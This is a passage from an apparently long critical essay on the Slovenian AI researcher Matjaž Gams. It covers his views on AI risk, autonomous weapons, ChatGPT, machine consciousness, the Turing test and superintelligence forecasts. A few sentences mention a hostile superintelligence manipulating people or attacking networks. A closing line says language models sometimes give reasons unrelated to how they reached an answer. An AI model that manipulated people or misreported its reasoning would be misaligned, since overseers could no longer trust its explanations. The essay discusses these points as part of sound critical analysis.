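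With realistic uncertainty about the origin of life, Sandberg and colleagues gave a 52 per cent chance that the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is below one, even before considering that no others have been detected. Taking this silence into account lowered their estimate for life arising by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. It lowered the median lifetime of a civilisation much less, from the million years they had assumed at the start to 450,000 at the lowest. They concluded that the silence is only very weak evidence that humans will soon die out.

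This uses the same ranges better, because it treats the silence as evidence against the existence of life as well as its survival.

Almost every civilisation would also have to destroy itself for self-destruction to explain the silence. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99 per cent did so, the remaining 1 per cent would still leave the paradox largely in place. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) defends another possibility, that fast-developing civilisations survive but stay detectable only briefly.

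Even if civilisations tend to destroy themselves, Gams's conclusion holds only if AI lowers the total risk. If the risk from everything else is 10 per cent over some period and AI would halve it, AI helps only if it adds less than about 5 percentage points of its own. Gams estimated neither the reduction nor the added risk, and the 2019 paper lists a conflict with superintelligence among the possible causes of human extinction. Speed may matter too, since faster progress leaves less time for safeguards.

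The Fermi argument is also a reason to doubt the remedy. Civilisations advanced enough to be detectable would probably have invented AI, and if they vanished anyway, it did not save them. It may even have destroyed them. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) discusses this idea, which comes from the astronomer Michael Garrett. One difficulty with it is that a superintelligence that outlived its makers might be detectable too.

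### Weapons, principles and robot rights

Gams's most practical work on AI's dangers concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Researchers released an open letter against them at the 2015 conference. Slovenia's AI society, SLAIS, held a panel discussion with the country's societies for informatics, cognitive science and computing, and the four then asked the prime minister to support a ban (SLAIS, 2015). They also wrote to the UN, according to Gams's 2017 editorial.

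He gave two reasons for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They would probably make war inhumane, because human fighters keep to at least some rules, and a ban was a precondition for stopping a superintelligence from "going viral and malignant". In the letter to Wareham he went further and called the danger from AI minuscule if there were no such weapons. That is hard to accept, because a hostile superintelligence could still attack computer networks or manipulate people, and the 2019 paper also mentions engineered viruses.

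Gams took the issue into politics during his 2017 to 2022 term in the National Council, the upper house of Slovenia's parliament. At his proposal, one of the council's commissions discussed a European Parliament resolution on autonomous weapons and asked the government for its position. The reply, Vlada Republike Slovenije's *Odgovor na vprašanje Komisije Državnega sveta za državno ureditev* (2020), supported the resolution and human control, but warned that a country opposing the weapons without common international rules could become militarily weaker. Gams told Wareham that politicians had not taken him seriously, though the government agreed with much of what he wanted in its written reply. Slovenia had also called for human control over such weapons at an international meeting in Geneva in November 2019, two years after a group of government experts first met there to discuss them.

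In his 2017 editorial, Gams also recommends the 23 Asilomar principles, guidelines for AI research from a Future of Life Institute conference that January. He describes how the organisers collected opinions, small groups revised them, and the final list kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported. He sorts the principles into research strategies, data rights and future issues, including superintelligence. The 90 per cent threshold shows agreement only among attendees, which is much less than the worldwide consensus he suggests.

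Gams also objected to giving machines rights. He wrote that the European Parliament had accepted legislation giving artificial systems some of the rights of living beings, which was "not dangerous yet, but clearly worrisome". His account of the legislation is wrong. In February 2017 the Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on civil law rules for robotics. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a future status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be liable for damage they cause. Legal personality does not require being alive, since companies already have it.

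### The information society rules

Gams increasingly based his expectations about AI on the growth of computing. *Relations between Electronics, Artificial Intelligence and Information Society through Information Society Rules* (Gams and Kolenik, 2021) collects 24 "laws" of very different kinds.

Some of these laws are measured regularities, such as Moore's law and Koomey's law. Under Koomey's law, the number of computations per joule of energy doubled every 1.57 years, slowing to every 2.6 years around 2000. Such trends can end, and Gams and Kolenik report that the growth of magnetic disk capacity had more or less stopped by 2019. Amdahl's law is a mathematical result that limits how much a task can be sped up by running parts of it in parallel. If a fraction p of the task can run in parallel, the whole task can run at most 1/(1 − p) times faster, however many processors are used, so a task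 that is 90 per cent parallel can run at most ten times faster. Other laws are rules of thumb, such as Brooks's law that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

"Gams' law", which he first presented in 2002, is a parable. Islanders trade pigs and coconuts until their king introduces paper money. If both the goods and the money are counted, the island is now twice as rich, and the king can print more money to buy goods abroad. A successor does the same with a digital currency. The elite grows richer, while the islanders have as many pigs as before. The story illustrates how whoever issues money can gain from it, but it contains no measurements. The doubling comes from counting money, which is a claim on goods, as if it were more goods.

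Gams and Kolenik expected computing to keep progressing at a similar pace for another decade or two. They defended Moore's law by pointing out that engineers had always found a new method when an old one reached its limit. That is a reasonable case for continued growth, but researchers had also revised the law to cover new quantities when old ones levelled off, which makes the law difficult to refute.

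They concluded from this growth that AI's ability to solve harder problems over time was "basically guaranteed", and that pessimism about AI had been "ill-founded from the start", because better electronics would sooner or later make AI advance. In the 1990s Gams had argued that faster computers would not bring intelligence any closer. The two positions are compatible only if solving ever harder problems is not a sign of intelligence.

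## Language models and the forecast of superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In March 2023 the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* asked Gams and Ivan Bratko whether this technology would lead to superintelligence. Bratko, a pioneer of AI in Slovenia, had supervised Gams's doctorate and run the Department of Intelligent Systems before him.

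In the interview with Kapitanovič (2023), Bratko called the idea nonsense. He thought ChatGPT was by far the best program for writing Slovenian, but called it a brilliant facade with no real content behind it. He argued that it could not reason reliably because it had no explicit representation of what a text means. When he and his students tried it on simple physics, it made worse mistakes than primary-school children and put the water level in a container above the rim. He expected little from more data and had more hope for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules.

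Gams called ChatGPT a phenomenal achievement and had told his students and colleagues to use it whenever they wrote or programmed. He compared it to a child that is still learning, said GPT-4 could already think twice as well, and asked critics to wait a few years. He conceded that ChatGPT was not a superintelligence, but he expected the trend to lead to one. Eight years earlier, he had written that computers had no true understanding.

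Gams gave no measure for "twice as well", but he was right to ask people to wait. Later models easily handle puzzles like the one about the water container and are especially strong in mathematics. Bratko was partly right about data, since much of the later improvement came from training models to work through problems step by step. But the models remained neural networks, mostly without the symbolic part he thought they needed.

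Gams compared the press coverage of ChatGPT's blunders with that of Tesla accidents. He said that Teslas were five to ten times safer than ordinary cars and had prevented five times as many accidents as they had been in, yet the media reported only the crashes. A list of failures does mean little without a count of successes, but he gave no source for his numbers, and Tesla's own figures compare driving with its Autopilot system, which happens mostly on motorways, with driving of every kind. Crashes are also easier to notice than some of ChatGPT's mistakes. Bratko pointed out that ChatGPT can change the meaning of a text while polishing it, and that a user who doesn't know the subject will miss the error.

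Bratko also worried about targeted political messages and flawlessly written scams, and he wanted to require a label on every machine-written text. Gams remarked that people always try to restrict new things, from steam engines to cars. Bratko replied that he only wanted to remove the harmful effects. The EU adopted a version of his proposal in its AI Act of 2024, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect.

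By October 2023 Gams was more dismissive of the largest risks. He and Mojca Ciglarič wrote in the preface to that year's Information Society conference, which opens *Kognitivna znanost* (edited by Slana Ozimič, Trpin and colleagues, 2023), that nobody had provided "a reasonably coherent scenario" of how a GPT a hundred times smarter could endanger people. Yet Gams's own journal had published a fault tree for such a catastrophe in its 2017 superintelligence issue. He may have found it unconvincing, but that is a different objection from saying that nobody had provided a coherent scenario.

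### Consciousness and the Turing test

Kapitanovič also asked whether AI would ever have the status of a living being. Bratko said it never would. Gams agreed that it shouldn't, but added that people would have to consider the question once AI passed the Turing test, because nobody is allowed to simply switch off a dog.

Gams took up the question of consciousness in *ChatGPT through Tononi's Definition of Consciousness*, his paper in the 2023 volume. He used integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. As Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain, the theory reasons from experience to the physical systems that could support it. It has five axioms about experience:

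- Intrinsic existence: an experience exists for the one who has it, whether or not anyone observes it.
- Composition: it has structure, such as colours and sounds that occur together.
- Information: it is specific, and differs from countless other possible experiences.
- Integration: it is a whole that nobody can divide into independent parts.
- Exclusion: it has definite content and boundaries.

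The theory assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), which roughly measures how much of the system's cause-and-effect structure would disappear if it were cut into parts. A camera sensor can be in an enormous number of states, but its light detectors work independently, so separating them loses nothing and Φ is practically zero.

Gams judged ChatGPT on each axiom from his own experience in AI and from ChatGPT's answers to questions about itself. When its answers differed from his own opinion, he went with his opinion. He did not calculate Φ, which nobody can do for a network of that size. He thought ChatGPT probably failed the axiom of intrinsic existence, because it only responds to input and has no feelings or desires. On the other four axioms, he saw a resemblance in how ChatGPT operates, but no experience behind it. He concluded that ChatGPT was not conscious by the theory's standard.

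ChatGPT's answers add almost nothing to this, because Gams suspected that people had largely written them by hand. The method also doesn't really apply the theory, in which consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. The same program could be conscious on one machine and unconscious on another while printing identical text. His conclusion does agree with the theory, since digital processors typically have negligible Φ (Mono, 2025, *Passing the Turing Test, Failing Consciousness*). But the theory is disputed, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

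Gams and Kramar (2024) extended this work in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Consciousness and Its Capability to Pass the Turing Test*, applying the same axioms and ranking versions of the Turing test by difficulty. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), they found that ChatGPT integrated and differentiated information better than earlier AI but remained fundamentally distinct from human consciousness. They thought it came close to passing the Turing test with naive questioners, but that experts could easily expose it.

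Later in 2024, in the conference paper *Intelligent Revolution*, Gams cited this study for a claim it contradicts, "the emergence of human-like properties such as consciousness" in advanced GPT models. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote, more cautiously, that AI begins to mirror human-like consciousness "in certain aspects". This wording fits the study, but the stronger claim leaves out the distinction between resemblance and experience that he had drawn a year earlier. In *Artificial Quantum Intelligence*, an undated training programme of the Jožef Stefan Institute, he describes language models as still lacking "self-awareness, reasoning, and adaptability".

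A Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025 gave a clearer result. Each questioner exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then chose which was human. Questioners chose GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of trials, as Mono reports. The model had been instructed to play a young person who uses slang. Without that instruction, they chose it in 36 per cent of trials. They chose ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent. Both GPT-4.5 results were above the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast.

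Kaber, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) dispute such claims because the experiments depart from Turing's instructions. They ran a version of the test with no time limit, using the older GPT-4 Turbo, and all but one of their participants identified the machine. The two results don't conflict, since the model and the time limit both differed. Both results fit Gams and Kramar's view that the outcome depends heavily on how hard the questioner tries.

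Mono argues that GPT-4.5 is still not conscious, partly because it keeps no state of its own between conversations. Even so, the five-minute result is reasonable grounds for starting the discussion of status that Gams promised in 2023.

### Merging with machines

*Intelligent Revolution* is mostly about people. Gams argues that they are already merging with their phones, watches and language models, so any measure of human intellect should now include these tools. He draws on the extended mind theory, which treats an external tool as part of a person's thinking when the person relies on it for memory or reasoning. His diagram shows the merger multiplying human capability several times, but he gives no data to support this.

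In the same paper, Gams contrasts fast progress in AI with a human society he describes as stagnating, held back by "decadent ideologies" that he doesn't name. To support his claim that the West is declining, he cites two books, Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* and Patrick Deneen's *Why Liberalism Failed*, but takes no measurements from either. Both are works of political argument, and many readers reject their conclusions. He also mentions falling trust in institutions, which surveys could test, but he presents none.

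Gams gave firmer evidence a year later in *Kako zanesljivi so klimatografski, demografski in AI modeli?* (2025), a paper on the reliability of forecasts. He cites Europe's measured fertility rate, which is below 1.5 children per woman, and infers that small nations such as the Slovenians could die out within a few hundred years. He grants that this depends on assumptions about migration. The inference also assumes that fertility stays low for centuries.

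The claim of stagnation also fits badly with the merger, because if a phone is part of its owner's mind, people are advancing along with their devices. Gams could reply that individuals are becoming more capable while institutions decay, but he would need evidence that institutions are decaying.

Gams proposes AI lessons in elementary school and calls them one of the best answers to inequality. They would help children who have no one at home to teach them, but would do much less for adults who lose their jobs, a danger the paper also lists. He wants regulation to promote research and development and not "pose additional bureaucratic burdens". He also asks for strong rules on bias, privacy and accountability, but doesn't explain how to reconcile the two aims.

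In 2025 Gams blamed the EU's AI Act for slowing innovation, citing long reviews and fines of up to 7 per cent of revenue. He wrote that companies such as Mistral AI were moving operations to the United States or Asia. But the 7 per cent fine applies only to banned practices, such as social scoring, and Mistral has kept its headquarters in Paris. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect when he wrote, so any slowdown he saw came mainly from anticipation of those duties or from other causes.

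### "Within a few years"

Gams made his boldest forecast in *Superintelligence is Coming* (2025), a keynote abstract for MIPRO, a Croatian computing convention. He wrote that superintelligence "could become a reality within a few years" and that society was adapting too slowly. He wanted to upgrade education, bureaucracy and healthcare with AI immediately. In an undated notice for a lecture in Skopje, also titled *Superintelligence is coming*, he makes much the same forecast and promises "tectonic changes".

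Slovenians have been quick to use generative AI. In the first quarter of 2026, 62 per cent of residents used it, about three times the share in 2024, according to national statistical office figures reported in Primorske novice's *Umetno inteligenco uporabljata že skoraj dve tretjini prebivalcev Slovenije* (2026). Gams's complaint fits organisations better, since only 9 per cent of companies had a document with guidelines for using AI.

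Both lectures draw on Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who extrapolates the exponential growth of computing. Kurzweil expects human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity, a point where machine intelligence transforms civilisation, by 2045. In the October 2025 paper, Gams says forecasts of superintelligence range from 2029 to 2040 and calls them uncertain. He also mentions that the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to take decades longer.

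For a seminar in Ljubljana on 2 April, Gams (2025), in *Superintelligence and Human Civilization*, promised to examine AI's capacities and limits with another tool, Chomsky's language hierarchy. The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal languages, meaning sets of strings of symbols, by the rules needed to generate them. Each class corresponds to a type of machine that can recognise its strings:

| Class | Machine | Example |
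|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed, finite memory | Any number of a's, then any number of b's |
| Context-free | Adds a stack, where only the top item is readable | n a's, then n b's |
| Context-sensitive | Memory proportional to the input's length | n a's, n b's, then n c's |
| Unrestricted | Turing machine | Programs that eventually stop |

A machine with fixed memory can't recognise the second example, because it would have to count arbitrarily many a's.

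The hierarchy can't show that superintelligence is near, because it classifies machines by what they could do in principle, and a forecast has to be about what they will do in practice and how soon. A language model that writes down intermediate steps and reads them back could, with unlimited space, imitate a Turing machine, which puts it in the top class, but an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be in that class too.

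In the summary of *Weak Intelligence*, Gams wrote that humans are in principle stronger computing mechanisms than current computers, which poses a problem for the forecast of superintelligence. If so, superintelligence would need a new kind of computer, unless the human advantage makes no difference to nearly everything people do. In the training programme, Gams looks for new hardware, proposing a three-year path from hybrid quantum and classical models to a quantum-assisted language model and finally an agent that solves problems independently. Quantum computers would speed up some calculations, but by Deutsch's result they wouldn't supply the extra computing power he attributes to humans. The language models that changed his mind also run on conventional chips.

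### Is a language model one model or many?

Gams restated the principle of multiple knowledge at the Ljubljana seminar. According to the abstract, intelligence "emerges through diverse interacting computational processes". This wording is looser than his 1995 thesis that any intelligence needs several models, and he doesn't state whether a language model counts as one model or several.

By Gams's original definition, GPT-4 looks like a single model, because it is one trained network and engineers adjust all its weights together to improve one set of predictions. Gams had said that only an intelligent program built on a single model would count against weak AI, so if GPT-4 is intelligent, it seems to be the counterexample he asked for.

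One defence is that some language models contain many subnetworks, known as experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. But the experts learn together, and none of them can answer a question alone, so they aren't much like the separate rule sets and decision trees in his 1991 experiments. Other models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, have no such experts. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, questioners took the Llama model for the human 56 per cent of the time when it adopted the same kind of persona.

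Gams could instead count the many patterns inside any large network as different models. That would save the strong thesis but make it nearly empty, because he introduced it to separate a few promising programs from the rest. A third reply is that language models aren't intelligent, but that is hard to reconcile with the IQ scores he now gives them. Unless he draws a clear line between one model and several, I think the strong thesis is either false or too vague to test.

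The general thesis, that combining models usually helps, has held up much better. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a language model solve the same problem many times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by about 18 percentage points. The solutions all came from one network, so even slight variety helped.

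### HomeDOCtor and the IQ of 150

Gams's practical example in both lectures is HomeDOCtor, his group's virtual doctor, which runs around the clock in Slovenia. It answers health questions with a general-purpose language model that draws on medical texts. In 2024 he wrote that the institute was close to donating it to all Slovenians. In the MIPRO abstract he gives it an "estimated IQ of 150" without naming a test or method.

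The IQ figure may come from the underlying language model. In the October 2025 paper, Gams gave GPT-3 an IQ of 100 to 120 and GPT-4 an IQ of 130 to 150, with a gain of 20 to 30 points per generation. He cited OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4, but OpenAI reported results on school and professional exams in it, not an IQ.

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. With the usual average of 100 and standard deviation of 15, about one person in 2,300 scores above 150. The score is useful because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Language models' abilities are much more uneven, and the models may have seen similar test questions in training. A high score would therefore be very weak evidence that HomeDOCtor can recognise a heart attack. Better evidence would be a comparison with doctors on the same cases, including a count of the emergencies each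 missed.

### Žalec and Bratko

The philosopher Bojan Žalec reached the opposite conclusion about superintelligence in *Človeški podobna umetna inteligenca in superinteligenca* (2024), arguing that neither it nor human-like AI is likely. He accepts that deep-learning systems are intelligent, but thinks their intelligence is of a different kind. His approach draws a good deal on Hubert Dreyfus, whom Gams had sided with in the 1990s.

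Žalec takes his case against human-like AI from Erik Larson's 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Larson argued that machine learning succeeds only by being narrow, so a system that learns chess well will not learn go well. He also argued that nobody knows how to build intuition, common sense or abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a likely explanation, as when a doctor sees a rash and suspects measles.

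The argument from narrowness is much weaker now that a single language model can explain a chess opening, help with a tax return and suggest causes for a rash. Engineers did not need a theory of intuition to build such a model, because its abilities came from training. Žalec's point that AI doesn't choose its own problems is stronger, since people still set most of its goals. But a system that solved nearly every problem better than people would be a superintelligence even if people chose the problems.

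Žalec cites a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet as an argument against superintelligence. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, since few people with very high IQs achieve anything exceptional and much of human ability lies in civilisation rather than in brains. He also observed that physics did not advance faster in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first, despite far more researchers and better tools. He expected intelligence to keep growing steadily, without an explosion.

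This is a good argument against treating an IQ of 150 as a measure of what HomeDOCtor can achieve. It is weaker against superintelligence, because steady growth can also pass the human level. Software has advantages over human geniuses because engineers can copy it thousands of times and change how it works.

In 2023 Bratko had objected that ChatGPT contained no explicit representation of meaning. At a round table at the Jožef Stefan Institute in October 2026, he said instead that people can judge a machine's understanding much as they judge each other's, by its answers and behaviour. By that standard a program could understand without such a representation, although Primorske novice, which reported the event, does not quote him as saying that current models do. The philosopher Olga Markič was more sceptical at the same event, because human understanding is also tied to the body, emotions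 and relationships.

Bratko also wanted AI systems to justify their answers, so that people could judge the arguments as they would an expert's. Language models sometimes give reasons that have little to do with how they reached an answer. A doctor could still check whether HomeDOCtor's stated reasons support its advice, but couldn't do that from an IQ score.
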